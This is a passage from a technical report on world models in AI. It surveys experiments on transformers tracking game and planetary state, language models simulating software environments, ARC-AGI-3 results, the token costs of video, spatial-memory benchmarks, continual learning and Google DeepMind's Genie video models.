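The training data made by far the largest difference. Random walks cover streets and turns that near-shortest routes miss, but that dataset also had almost three times as many tokens. A wider network did not help with detours, and the narrower one lost track of its position less often. Training the network to predict its own next features as well as the next token improved its knowledge of the streets, which gives some support to LeCun's preference for predicting features. But this barely changed its success with detours, and the network was still a transformer.

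### Orbits without forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used a transfer test on planetary motion. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, giving it the coordinates of the planets and asking for the next position. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 percent of the variation in positions. The researchers then asked whether it could easily learn to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

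F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They fine-tuned the network, meaning that they trained it a little further, on the true force at 1 percent of the points in our own solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor. They repeated the exercise with thousands of solar systems and searched for the formula that best described the network's answers. Five samples produced five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), in which distance plays no part at all. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in every sample, so the task was possible with the right state.

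The network may not have needed the force to predict orbits, since Kepler predicted them from their geometry before Newton explained them. But the researchers also fine-tuned the network on 100 other small datasets built from the planets' positions, velocities and masses, and it often gave similar answers for very different states. Not needing the force does not explain that result, because a planet's next position depends on its current position and velocity.

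In the same paper, the researchers returned to Othello. They gave each board a random label, fine-tuned networks on 100 examples, and checked whether different sequences of moves leading to the same board received the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70, while an untrained one scored 0.71. When they instead fine-tuned networks to draw the board, the drawings were often wrong but still allowed the right set of next moves. Vafa and colleagues suspect that the networks group together boards with the same legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues found such grouping in the taxi model too, but that model also had an accurate map. The grouping even helped, because when the model mistook one intersection for another, a turn that was legal at the mistaken one was often legal at the true one.

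Network type mattered in a simpler test, where the network had to track an agent moving left and right along a line of five positions. An LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, scored 0.78 for treating equal positions alike, and the transformer scored 0.48. This fits the earlier point that recurrent networks are better suited to updating a state one step at a time, but the transformer had to answer without writing down intermediate positions.

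Small models like these let researchers control all the training data and know the true state at every step, so a success can prove that next-token training can produce a world model. A failure is weaker evidence about large language models, whose training data includes physics textbooks and many problems where force matters. Vafa and colleagues also tested three large models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, a model received 450 positions of a planet, along with the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt called the force values "outcomes" and did not mention force. Most of the predictions were poor. All three models can state Newton's law of gravitation, which within one solar system reduces to a constant divided by the squared distance, so they apparently failed to identify when to apply it. The experiment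 was small and used models from 2025, so it cannot show how current models would do.

### Language models as simulators

A large language model can also take the place of the environment by predicting what happens after an agent types a command. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in five text environments, including ALFWorld, a simulated household, and WebShop, a simulated online store. A prediction counted as correct only if it exactly matched the environment's actual response.

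Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted 65 percent of ALFWorld's responses without examples and 77 percent after seeing three. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model fine-tuned on recorded interactions (40,000 runs for ALFWorld), reached 99.9 percent. In WebShop, Claude scored 59 percent without examples and 57 percent with them, while the fine-tuned model scored 79 percent. Training on how an environment responds to actions thus improved predictions more than using a stronger general model did. Some of the gain probably came from learning to match the environment's wording, however. In a text adventure, three examples raised GPT-5's score from 9 to 44 percent, which is more than it could plausibly have learned about that world from them.

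In a more demanding test, the researchers let agents act inside the fine-tuned model's predictions, then replayed the same actions in the original environment to see whether they still worked. With GPT-5 as the agent, 87 percent of the replayed household attempts succeeded, close to the 91 percent it achieved by acting there directly. In the shop, the figures were 31 and 51 percent. The shop returns search results from a catalogue the simulator can't access, so the simulator can't predict every product by reasoning alone. It would need access to the missing information, for example by looking it up.

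*MemWM* (2026) argues that ordinary next-state scores partly hide errors in such facts, because a predicted page can be mostly right but wrong about the one detail that determines what to do. It proposes giving the simulator an external memory of rules and facts it tends to get wrong, which changes the system design but not the network. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text world models, reports that language models identify the next state on a computer fairly reliably but do much worse at planning whole procedures.

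In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team trained a larger simulator that predicts the results of actions in seven kinds of software environment, including command lines, web browsers and Android phones. For graphical environments, it uses text descriptions of the screen instead of pixels. The team first trained language models on more than 10 million recorded interactions, then taught them to reason about the next state before predicting it, and finally used reinforcement learning to reward accurate predictions. The simulator outperformed existing frontier models on a benchmark the team built from real interactions.

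The Qwen team also tested whether predicting an environment helps a model act in it. Agents that practised in the simulator improved more than agents trained only in real environments. The simulator can create awkward situations on request, such as a disk that fills up halfway through an installation. In a separate experiment, training a model to predict environments before teaching it to act improved its results on seven agent benchmarks. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) compares this second approach to the world-action models used in robotics, where one network learns both to predict and to act.

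Computer programs are convenient worlds to predict because running a program reveals its exact state after every line. *CWM* (2025) presents Meta's Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter transformer trained on records of Python programs as they run. Each line of code is an action, and the values of the variables are the state. *Debugging code world models* (2026) illustrates the format with a function that adds 1 to its input. The model is given that x is 3 and the line that performs the addition, and has to predict that the new variable is 4. According to *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026), the training records came from more than 120 million functions, and the model can reliably predict how programs run, line by line.

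When Meta's researchers asked the model to jump straight to a function's result in this format, it did worse than with ordinary prompts that included examples. This is expected if a transformer needs to write out intermediate steps to follow many changes. Learning to predict execution also seems to help with other programming work. *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (2026), a survey of models for code, cites experiments in which adding execution records and runnable software environments to the training data improved performance on later tasks.

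### Games without instructions

All these simulators learned from many recorded examples of their environments. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, instead tests whether a model can work out the rules of a new environment by acting in it. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) describes hundreds of turn-based games that come with no instructions, rules or stated goals. A player has to try actions, see what changes and infer what counts as winning. Scores depend on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so random trial and error gets a low score.

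Every frontier model tested scored below 1 percent when the benchmark launched in March 2026 (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). By July the record was 7.8 percent, and Claude Opus 5 then raised it to 30.2 percent (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*). The benchmark was solved by November, eight months after its release, when ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7 percent.

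Part of that rise came from how the model was connected to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two setups for the same model, which was released in September. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
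|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When the model could keep only its notes, more run-time compute helped a great deal. Once it could keep its reasoning, extra compute hardly mattered, and the runs cost less. So the limit in the standard setup was mostly memory, which is a matter of system design. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, considers such settings fair if they are available to all users and were not developed for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. These settings can't account for the whole rise in scores, because GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent even with notes only, far above the models available at launch. Developers have not said how much of that gain came from training compute, data or changes to the network.

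GPT-6 Astra's notes show that it built explicit models of the games. It recorded, in its own compressed notation, where objects were, which controls moved them and what it planned to do next. One entry gave the turn number, the player's coordinates and direction, and whether the player was carrying anything. In a different setup that let it run code, it wrote one program that modelled the guards' patrols in a maze game and another that compared its predictions with what happened. Chu and colleagues reserve the highest of their three levels of world modelling for systems that revise their own model when its predictions fail. GPT-6 Astra did this within a game, although it revised its notes and programs rather than its weights.

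GPT-6 Astra also learned quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and at its maximum setting with reasoning preserved, the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. This weakens the claim that language models can only repeat what they learned in training. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and nothing moves while the model thinks. ARC Prize says that the games do not represent the complexity of the real world and that solving them does not prove human-level general intelligence.

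The evidence is strong enough to conclude that next-token training can produce a world model. In these experiments, the world model's accuracy depended mostly on whether the training data covered the relevant states and actions. Using the world model reliably is even harder. The taxi network lost track of its position even though its map was good, and GPT-6 Astra did much worse when it couldn't keep its reasoning. Almost all of these tests represented the world as text, symbols or a simple grid. A robot in a kitchen first has to work out where a mug is from camera images, and remember its position when something blocks the view.

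## Sensing and remembering a continuous stream

A household robot receives several camera images a second, so even a few minutes of video is a lot for a model to process and remember.

### Turning images and sound into tokens

To prepare an image for a transformer, an encoder cuts it into square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side. A colour patch then consists of 768 numbers (256 pixels with three colour values each). The encoder multiplies these numbers by a learned matrix, adds information about the patch's position and passes all the patches through several transformer layers, which combine information from different patches. The output is one list of features per patch. The features of a patch showing part of a mug's handle can therefore also carry information about the rest of the mug.

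In a multimodal language model, which takes in images or sound as well as text, a small network called a projector then converts each patch's features into a list of numbers, the same length as the lists the model uses for words. The system inserts these lists, called image tokens, into the text. For example, the question "Is this mug full?" might follow 300 image tokens, and attention works across both the image and the text. Many models also label each image token with its row, column and time. The labels don't include distance from the camera, so the model has to infer depth from the picture.

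Some systems replace each patch's features with the closest entry in a fixed codebook of several thousand patterns. This gives images a finite vocabulary, as in Henighan and colleagues' video transformers. The replacement loses some detail because slightly different patches get the same entry.

Sound needs far fewer tokens. An encoder usually cuts a recording into short overlapping slices, measures the strength of each frequency in every slice and turns the measurements into feature vectors. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper produces 50 of these vectors per second of audio.

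### What an hour of video costs

The published settings of a robot world model from Meta make the cost of video easy to calculate. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, use frames of 240 by 320 pixels, which divide into 15 rows of 20 patches, or 300 tokens. With two cameras and 5 frames a second, this gives

300 × 2 × 5 = 3,000 tokens per second

3,000 × 3,600 = 10.8 million tokens per hour

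The robot's action and its proprioception (the sensed position of its own joints) add only two tokens per time step. Doubling the resolution in both directions quadruples the video tokens to 43.2 million an hour. Even at the lower resolution, a model with room for a million tokens would fill up in about five and a half minutes.

In ordinary attention, the network compares each token with every earlier one, so n tokens require about n²/2 comparisons in each layer. A minute of this video takes about 16 billion comparisons per layer, and an hour, which is 60 times as long, takes 3,600 times as many, or 58 trillion. The system also has to store intermediate results for every token that later tokens may draw on.

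RoboJEPA avoids this growth by attending only to the last 8 time steps, or 1.6 seconds. Each token then attends to at most about 4,800 others, and an hour takes about 52 billion comparisons per layer, roughly 1,100 times fewer than with full attention. But if a cereal box hides the mug for two seconds, every frame that showed the mug has left the window. Some information can last longer because each step's features already draw on earlier steps. However, RoboJEPA's training clips were only 16 frames long, so it had little opportunity to learn to retain a mug's position for minutes.

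### Understanding a scene from a few views

The best general models now come close to people on single images and short clips. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, September 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra and five other models with people and specialised vision systems on 55 benchmarks.

| Task | Best general model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning in 2D | 96.0 | 95.8 (people) |
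| Spatial reasoning in 3D and across views | 89.6 | 94.1 (people) |
| Video understanding | 75.6 | 82.6 (people) |
| Outlining objects throughout a video | 84.5 | 91.0 (specialised system) |
| Depth estimation, error | 0.63 | 0.44 (specialised system) |
| 3D reconstruction, error | 1.40 | 0.61 (specialised system) |

The models interpret scenes better than they measure them. This weakness matters when a robot reaches for a handle. It need not limit the whole robot, because its builders can add a depth camera or a specialised depth network.

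*FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can work out what a scene would look like after an object moves. The model receives a picture and a description of the movement, then answers a question about the result, such as whether one object would now hide another. On real images of robot workspaces, GPT-6 Astra scored 89.9 percent and people scored 77.2 percent. In simulated homes, the model scored 60.2 percent and people scored 64.2 percent. The comparison is rough because the model and the people answered different subsets of the questions, and the human score for simulated homes is based on only 120 answers.

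Models do worse when they have to act. *TuringSpace* (2026) uses interactive spatial puzzles modelled on CAPTCHAs. People solved 94.1 percent of them, taking 33 seconds on average, and GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1 percent. People solved all three versions of a task 84.8 percent of the time, compared with 58.4 percent for the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 52.0 percent on tasks that combined space and time.

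Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *S-Mind*, used probes to find out why smaller models struggle with several views of one room. In a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters, the probe could recover the 3D positions of 61 percent of the patches in the first photo, but only 11 percent of the patches in the other photos, which the model had to place on the same map. Fine-tuning on spatial questions improved the model's answers considerably but raised the second figure to at most 16 percent, so the model had improved without learning to merge the views.

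The researchers then added a few extra tokens after the images and changed the training objective so that a small separate network could recover the 3D position of every patch and camera from those tokens' features. When the model's reasoning moves to a new viewpoint ("standing by the sofa, facing the shelf"), the model produces the tokens again to describe the scene from there. The share of patches from other photos that the probe could place rose to 65 percent. The table shows average accuracy on four spatial benchmarks.

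| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2% |
| Same model, fine-tuned on spatial questions | 62.3% |
| Same model, with reinforcement learning as well | 67.3% |
| S-Mind, 4 billion parameters | 72.8% |
| S-Mind, 9 billion parameters | 74.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 73.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | 74.2% |

S-Mind's training questions came partly from the same sources as two of the benchmarks, so comparing it with the two large models overstates its advantage. It is fairer to compare it with the other 9-billion-parameter versions. The new objective added 6.8 points beyond fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, while going from 4 to 9 billion parameters added only 1.2. In a separate test, the extra tokens made almost no difference without the 3D targets, so the gain did not come from extra computation. The network type stayed the same throughout.

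Suitable data can also make up for a model's small size, at least on a narrow task. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 420,000 questions about simulated homes, its score on new simulated homes rose by 29.5 points to 76.3 percent, higher than both GPT-6 Astra and people scored. On real images it reached only 59.6 percent, about 30 points below GPT-6 Astra.

### Remembering minutes and hours

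To fit a long video into a model, researchers usually keep only some frames. *Towards Spatial Supersensing in the Wild* (Gu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 442 real videos, which averaged 39 minutes, with the longest running more than four hours. Most models received 128 frames per video, or about one every 18 seconds for an average video and one every two minutes for the longest. The questions covered the order of places and objects, the direction the camera moved and the number of objects of a given kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 44.4 percent, and GPT-5.4 scored 34.5 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent on the multiple-choice questions, which made up most of the test.

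The average score for open models fell from 35.0 percent on videos under ten minutes to 26.3 percent on those over two hours. Models were better at identifying when objects first appeared than when they last appeared. For example, Qwen3-VL-8B put first appearances in the right order 50 percent of the time, but last appearances only 31 percent of the time. A robot looking for a mug needs to know when and where the mug last appeared. Some of these failures may be due to missing input, since frames 18 seconds apart often can't show which way a camera was moving.

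Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *OVO-S-Bench*, a benchmark of 1,680 questions about videos of walks, drives and household activities. The model sees only the video up to the moment of the question. People scored 92.2 percent when they could rewatch the video and 86.6 percent when they watched it once without knowing the question. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.2 percent. Most models did worst on questions that required a map of the whole route. In a test of five models, doubling the frames from 128 to 256 improved scores by at most 0.3 points and sometimes lowered them. Choosing frames only from the parts of the video that contained the answer also added no more than 0.3 points, so the models had the relevant images but failed to combine them.

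Newer models would probably do better on both tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 89.6 on Rasheed and colleagues' tests of 3D and multi-view reasoning, compared with 66.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did best on both of the tests above. People also make mistakes over long routes. In *KilometerVision* (2026), a test of spatial understanding in large-scale videos, they averaged 71.3 percent and often failed to notice that a route had returned to an earlier place. Two of the models tested did better than people at recognizing these returns.

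The main ways to handle long streams differ in how their cost grows and in what they lose.

| Method | Cost as the video gets longer | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | Grows with the square of the length | Nothing, until the context is full |
| Sliding window | Constant per frame | Most of what is older than the window |
| Compression (merging or dropping tokens) | Lower, but still grows unless memory has a fixed size | Details that seemed unimportant before the question came |
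| Recurrent state (a fixed-size summary) | Constant per frame | Details that later updates overwrite |
| Explicit memory with retrieval | Storage and search grow with what the system saves | Anything it didn't save or can't find |

Compression often discards the footage needed to answer a question. For questions about the whole route, three methods that Li and colleagues examined kept on average only 14 to 42 percent of the relevant footage. Yet the models were no more likely to answer correctly when more of it was kept, which again suggests that storage was not their main problem.

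In *Spatial-TTT* (2026), some of the network's weights serve as memory, a form of recurrent state that the system updates with small training steps as the video arrives. Its performance stayed stable on videos too long for other models' context or memory. But a small version scored only 27.9 percent in Gu and colleagues' tests. On OVO-S-Bench, Spatial-TTT scored 3.5 points below the model it was built from, although it gained 2.0 points on whole-route questions.

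*Cambrian-S* (2025) argues that larger models and longer contexts will not be enough, and that a model should use its predictions to select what to remember. Its system substantially outperformed leading commercial models on VSI-SUPER, a benchmark from the same paper that joins short clips into long videos. But *Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing* (2025) showed that a simple program that matches images to text could do well on much of the benchmark without combining information over time. Other methods could exploit regularities such as rooms that never repeat. On the two newer benchmarks, the version of Cambrian-S trained to predict upcoming frames scored slightly below the plain version (33.4 against 34.2 percent, and 34.9 against 36.8 percent). Selecting memories by prediction may still be a good idea, but these results do not show an advantage.

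OVO-S-Bench also allows a comparison between larger models and redesigned ones. Qwen3-VL scored 46.8 percent with 4 billion parameters and 53.6 percent with 235 billion, still 38.6 points below people. Of 15 models that other researchers had adapted for streaming, compression, spatial reasoning or robotics, 13 scored below the general models they started from. Li and colleagues did not control for differences in training data, so the lower scores could be due to narrow data rather than the designs.

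### Touch and force

A camera may not show that a wet mug is slipping until the mug has moved, but a sensor in the gripper can register the change in force earlier. A typical force sensor in a robot's wrist measures three forces and three torques, so even at 1,000 readings a second it produces 6,000 numbers a second, while one of RoboJEPA's low-resolution cameras produces more than a million. Other touch sensors film a soft gel from behind as objects press into it, and an ordinary image encoder can process the pictures.

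Neither compute nor the transformer is an obvious obstacle to using touch. RoboJEPA already turns a complete reading of a robot's joints into one token, and force readings could enter a model the same way. But recordings of touch are scarce. RoboJEPA's training data combine 23 public datasets with 15,022 hours of video, 6,692 of them synchronised with actions, but the model's only inputs are images, actions and proprioception. People upload videos for their own reasons, while hardly anyone records touch. Touch sensors also differ in shape and material, so data from one gripper may not suit another.

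### Learning after deployment

Even a robot with good senses and a long memory may meet something its training did not cover, such as a new kind of mug, and with fixed weights it can adapt only through its context or notes. The difficulty with updating the weights is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning can destroy old learning. The computation required is fairly modest, since a training step takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as a prediction on the same data.

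A model with a single weight w shows how this happens. Suppose w sets the strength of the grip, and the best value is 1 for dry mugs and 3 for wet ones. After training on dry mugs, w is 1. If the robot then trains only on wet mugs, with an error of (w − 3)², w moves to 3 and the error on dry mugs rises from 0 to 4. Nothing in the new objective protects the old skill. One remedy is to add a penalty for moving away from the old value:

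(w − 3)² + λ(w − 1)²

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the minimum is at w = (3 + λ)/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, w is 2 and the error is 1 for both kinds of mug. Methods such as elastic weight consolidation apply this idea to large networks and put stronger penalties on changing the weights that mattered more to earlier tasks.

Another approach, replay, mixes old examples into the new training data. With one weight and equal numbers of wet and dry mugs, the weight also ends at 2 under replay. A larger network that can detect whether a mug is wet could learn both grips, because the replayed data includes both cases. But the system has to store old examples or generate substitutes. Developers can also freeze the original weights and train small additional modules called adapters, or leave the network unchanged and store new information in an external memory.

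The S-Mind experiments contain a recent example of forgetting. Fu and colleagues first trained their 4-billion-parameter model to represent 3D positions, then fine-tuned it to answer questions. They could recover 49 percent of the points from the special tokens when they left the 3D targets out of this second stage, and 76 percent when they included the targets at a low weight. A higher weight protected the 3D information no better and made the answers worse. The researchers used adapters at every stage, so adapters alone did not prevent forgetting.

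The "big world" hypothesis, which Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton set out in 2024, implies that even a very large model would need to keep learning. The world contains more than any agent can store, so an agent can't learn one fixed policy that is best everywhere. It does better to use its limited capacity for its current surroundings and adapt as they change. A kitchen robot, for example, could specialise in one family's mugs and relearn when the family buys new ones.

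Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, express the idea mathematically. They treat the agent as a finite program running inside an environment that can carry out any computation. The environment is always larger than the agent because it contains the agent. They define a goal called interactivity, which rewards behaviour that is increasingly complex but still predictable from the agent's past experience. An agent pursuing this goal does worse if it stops learning.

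The result depends heavily on that goal, which rewards continual adaptation by design. A robot that only has to carry mugs to the sink might do well for years with fixed weights. The proof shows that making an agent larger cannot by itself remove the need to adapt if the goal keeps requiring new behaviour. It doesn't show that learning has to change a neural network's weights, because the agent's internal state in the proof can include any kind of stored information.

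In a synthetic test of this ability, Lewandowski and colleagues found that standard nonlinear deep networks struggled to keep adapting. Deep linear networks, which can represent only much simpler relationships, did better as they grew. A purely linear network would be impractical for controlling a robot, but the result suggests that extra capacity helps only if the learning method can keep using it.

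### Which limit binds

For perception, the evidence suggests that the limit is training data and objectives rather than the transformer. S-Mind's 3D targets helped more than doubling the model's size did, and simulated examples made a small model much better at predicting the results of movement. OpenAI has not said where GPT-6 Astra's gains came from, so compute may still have contributed to its much broader ability. For touch, the limit is clearly data.

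System design limits memory more than compute does. Full attention over hours of video takes too much compute for a robot, but more compute alone would not be enough, because models also failed when they had the right frames. They need to build a map and keep it up to date. S-Mind builds one from a few photos, and its developers list scenes that persist and change over time as future work. If training a model to maintain such a map over hours solved the problem, the limit would have been the training objective.

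The main limits on continued learning are the training method and a system design that fixes the weights at deployment. A working robot produces new data all day, and the extra computation is manageable, but developers lack a dependable way to add new skills without damaging old ones. This judgement is the least certain of the three because the evidence comes from small models and synthetic tests rather than from robots that have learned on the job for months.

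## World models that generate video

Once the robot has found the mug, it has to predict what each possible movement would do. One way is to generate the video its camera would record during that movement. An ordinary video generator turns a prompt into a finished clip, but a robot needs a model that accepts a new action at every step and shows its effect. Researchers call this action-conditioned generation.

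### From one frame to the next

The best-known models of this kind are Google DeepMind's Genie series. *Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) describes how the second version works. An encoder compresses each frame into a small grid of features. A transformer generates the next grid from the grids of the past frames and the latest action, such as a key press, and a decoder turns the new grid into a picture. The system then adds the new grid to the past ones and repeats the cycle with the next action. In the kitchen, the action might be "raise the gripper by one centimetre", and the next pictures should show the mug one centimetre higher with the coffee still level.

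The transformer uses the same kind of causal mask as a language model, so each frame can draw on earlier frames but not later ones. The main difference is that Genie 2 produces each grid by diffusion, while a language model picks tokens from a list.

Genie 2 also uses a technique called classifier-free guidance to make it follow the player's controls more closely. In the general form of this technique, the model makes one prediction with the action (p₁) and one without it (p₀), then combines them:

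p = p₀ + w(p₁ − p₀)

With w = 1, the result is the prediction with the action. Setting w = 2 doubles the difference the action makes. This helps when key presses would otherwise have too little effect, but the formula doesn't ensure that the result is physically correct. For example, a generated gripper could respond promptly and still lift the mug too far.

A conventional game engine stores the position of every object and computes what happens next from programmed rules. In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, the Genie team explains that its model has no such engine and itself generates effects such as spilled water or a rolling ball. So nobody has to program a kitchen, but the model also has no stored variable for the position of a mug in it. If the mug goes out of view, the model has to recover its position from past frames.

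Those past frames are the model's own output, so errors build up as in any rollout. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) say in *Genie 3* that this makes generating a world frame by frame harder than generating a whole video at once. Genie 2's developers published some of its failures, including one in which a ghost appeared in a garden while the player did nothing.

### Learning actions from unlabelled video

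To learn what actions do, a model would ideally train on video with a record of every action, but most internet video has no such record. The first Genie, which generated two-dimensional worlds, inferred the actions instead.

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes the training in two stages. First, an encoder and decoder learn to compress and reconstruct frames. Then an action model and a dynamics model learn together. The action model compares successive frames and summarises the change in a short code, and the dynamics model predicts the next frame from the past frames and that code. The code is too small to contain the whole next frame, so it is most useful if it carries information that the past frames don't, such as whether the player jumped. During play, the user chooses the code instead of the action model. The codes have no labels such as "jump" or "move left",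 but each has a fairly consistent effect, so a player can learn the controls by trying them.

This method makes much more video useful for training, which eases the shortage of action data but doesn't remove it. A code can capture a change that nobody controlled, such as a cat walking into the kitchen. Before a robot could use the codes, its developers would have to match them to motor commands, which requires some recordings of the robot.

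### Genie 2 to Genie 4

Genie 2 generated three-dimensional worlds from a single image and let people act in them with a keyboard and mouse. It could show the results of different actions from the same starting frame, which a robot needs to compare ways of lifting a mug. The best version was too slow for live play, and a faster one produced worse pictures.

Genie 3, released in August 2025, ran in real time and could bring back scenery that had been out of view for up to a minute. Users could also type an event, such as a change in the weather, and the model would add it to the world. Parker-Holder and Fruchter note that the agent doesn't necessarily perform these events itself, and that it can perform only a limited range of actions directly, so typing "the mug rises" doesn't test whether a particular arm movement would lift the mug. The developers also told a16z speedrun, in *Inside Google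 DeepMind's Quest to Build Infinite Digital Worlds*, that the model handled scenes with a lot of movement less well and that the motion tended to fade.

Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 in October 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, users can move the camera, add characters or change the weather by typing while the simulation runs. The model also generates sound, including its characters' speech. The company lists as limits that visual details can drift and objects may not persist, especially in long simulations, after several complex edits or as the user moves around, and that interactions between users, several independent agents and their surroundings are still hard to model accurately. It does not list contact between objects as a limit, and advertises worlds in which objects collide. Its demonstrations don't measure whether those collisions are accurate enough to train a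 gripper.

Reports about how long these worlds last seem to conflict. The Indian Express reports that Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double its predecessor's limit, although Google DeepMind had already claimed several minutes for Genie 3. The figures measure different things:

| System | Duration | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Genie 2, December 2024 | Up to 1 minute, mostly 10–20 seconds in the examples | How long the world stays consistent |
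| Genie 3, August 2025 | Several minutes | How long the world stays largely consistent |
| Genie 3, August 2025 | Up to 1 minute | How far back its visual memory reaches |
| Project Genie, January 2026 | 60 seconds | Maximum length of a generated world |
| Genie 4, Google DeepMind | A few minutes | Continuous interaction |
| Genie 4, press reports | Up to 2 minutes | How long a scene stays consistent |

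Project Genie, the public prototype built on Genie 3, has a 60-second limit, according to *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026). The claim that the duration doubled probably compares Genie 4 with this limit or with Genie 3's one-minute memory. A Russian report from The Geek, *Google представила Genie 4 для создания интерактивных миров со звуком*, compares about two minutes for Genie 4 with one for Genie 3. Google DeepMind describes both models as allowing "a few minutes" of interaction, which shows no clear increase. Either way, the robot could rehearse carrying one mug to the sink, but not clearing a whole kitchen.

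In May 2026 the Genie team told heise online, in *Like 2021 with LLMs*, that world models were about where language models had been in 2021. If they are right, larger models and better engineering could still bring large gains, as they did for language models, though this assumes that video models will improve with scale in the same way.

### A language model as director

Genie 4 generates its worlds with help from Gemini models. Google DeepMind says that one of them, the multimodal Gemini Omni, bases the simulation on how real things look and behave, while others do the reasoning that helps keep events coherent. ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026) describes a guiding agent based on Gemini 3.8 Flash that breaks a task into steps, monitors the scene as it runs, checks whether each step has been completed and changes the plan if a user intervenes.

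In an experiment with robots, Gemini 4 Argon wrote a detailed plan for a task and passed the steps to Genie 4 as text captions while the simulation was running. For the mug, the captions might be "grip the handle", "lift the mug" and "move it over the sink", and Genie would generate the pictures. The Indian Express quotes Google DeepMind as calling such "hybrid world models" a promising path, because they combine the structured reasoning of code and language models with detailed visual simulation.

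NVIDIA's Cosmos 3, a family of world models for machines that act in the physical world, makes a similar division by pairing a transformer that reasons with one that generates. Both systems combine a world model with language-model technology rather than replacing that technology. Genie 2 already used the same type of network as language models, and Genie 4 adds whole language models to the system. This counts against presenting world models and language models as rivals, although it fits the view that a language model alone isn't enough.

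The combination also makes it harder to tell what the video model has learned. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises this problem for text prompts in general. When a generated apple falls, the model may have predicted the fall from the scene or simply followed a prompt that described it. Captions from a planner create the same doubt. Given the caption "lift the mug", the model may show a successful lift even where a real wet mug would slip, but a robot's developers need to see when the plan fails. To test the model's prediction, they would have to give it the arm's movements without describing the result.

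### Scaling on simple mechanics

A video model could predict a falling mug because it has learned something like the law of gravity, or because it has seen many similar falls. If it has learned the law, its predictions should stay accurate under unfamiliar conditions. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested this with simple two-dimensional videos of balls that moved at constant speed, collided or fell along a curve. They trained diffusion transformers from scratch, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Each model received three frames, enough to work out the balls' speeds, and had to generate the rest.

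For balls moving at constant speed, a model with 22.5 million parameters, trained on 30,000 videos, had an average velocity error of 0.022 under conditions like those in its training videos. With 310 million parameters and 3 million videos, the error fell to 0.012. The simulator's own videos gave an error of 0.010 because the software that measured the balls' speeds was slightly imprecise. So scaling removed most of the error that came from the model.

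The researchers then tested the models on balls whose sizes or speeds lay outside the training range. The large model's error was 0.427, about 36 times as high as under familiar conditions, and neither more data from the original range nor a larger model reduced it. Tripling the training steps also made little difference to the models' results. By this report's test, compute was not the limit here. The models would have needed either training data that covered the new speeds or a different design that could generalise to them.

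The mistakes suggest that the models were copying similar examples. When the training videos showed only fast balls moving left or right, a slow ball could reverse direction in the generated video. In another test, models trained on red balls and blue squares could turn a red square into a ball, because they matched examples by colour before shape. Overall, colour had the most influence, followed by size, speed and shape.

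Results were more encouraging for new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues built each scene from four of eight objects, using 60 of the 70 combinations for training and the other 10 for testing. As the training set grew from 600,000 to 6 million videos, the share of generated videos that looked physically wrong fell from 67 to 10 percent. This matters for household robots because most new kitchens are new arrangements of familiar things. A model that has seen many mugs and trays may cope with a new pairing, even if it fails on a mug much heavier than any in its training data.

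These experiments are now two years old, and the models were tiny by current standards. A model trained on millions of varied real videos has been trained on a much wider range of speeds and weights, so fewer situations are unfamiliar to it, and it might also learn more general rules. The study shows that good predictions under familiar conditions don't prove a model has learned such rules, but it can't show that larger models lack them.

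### Tests against real events

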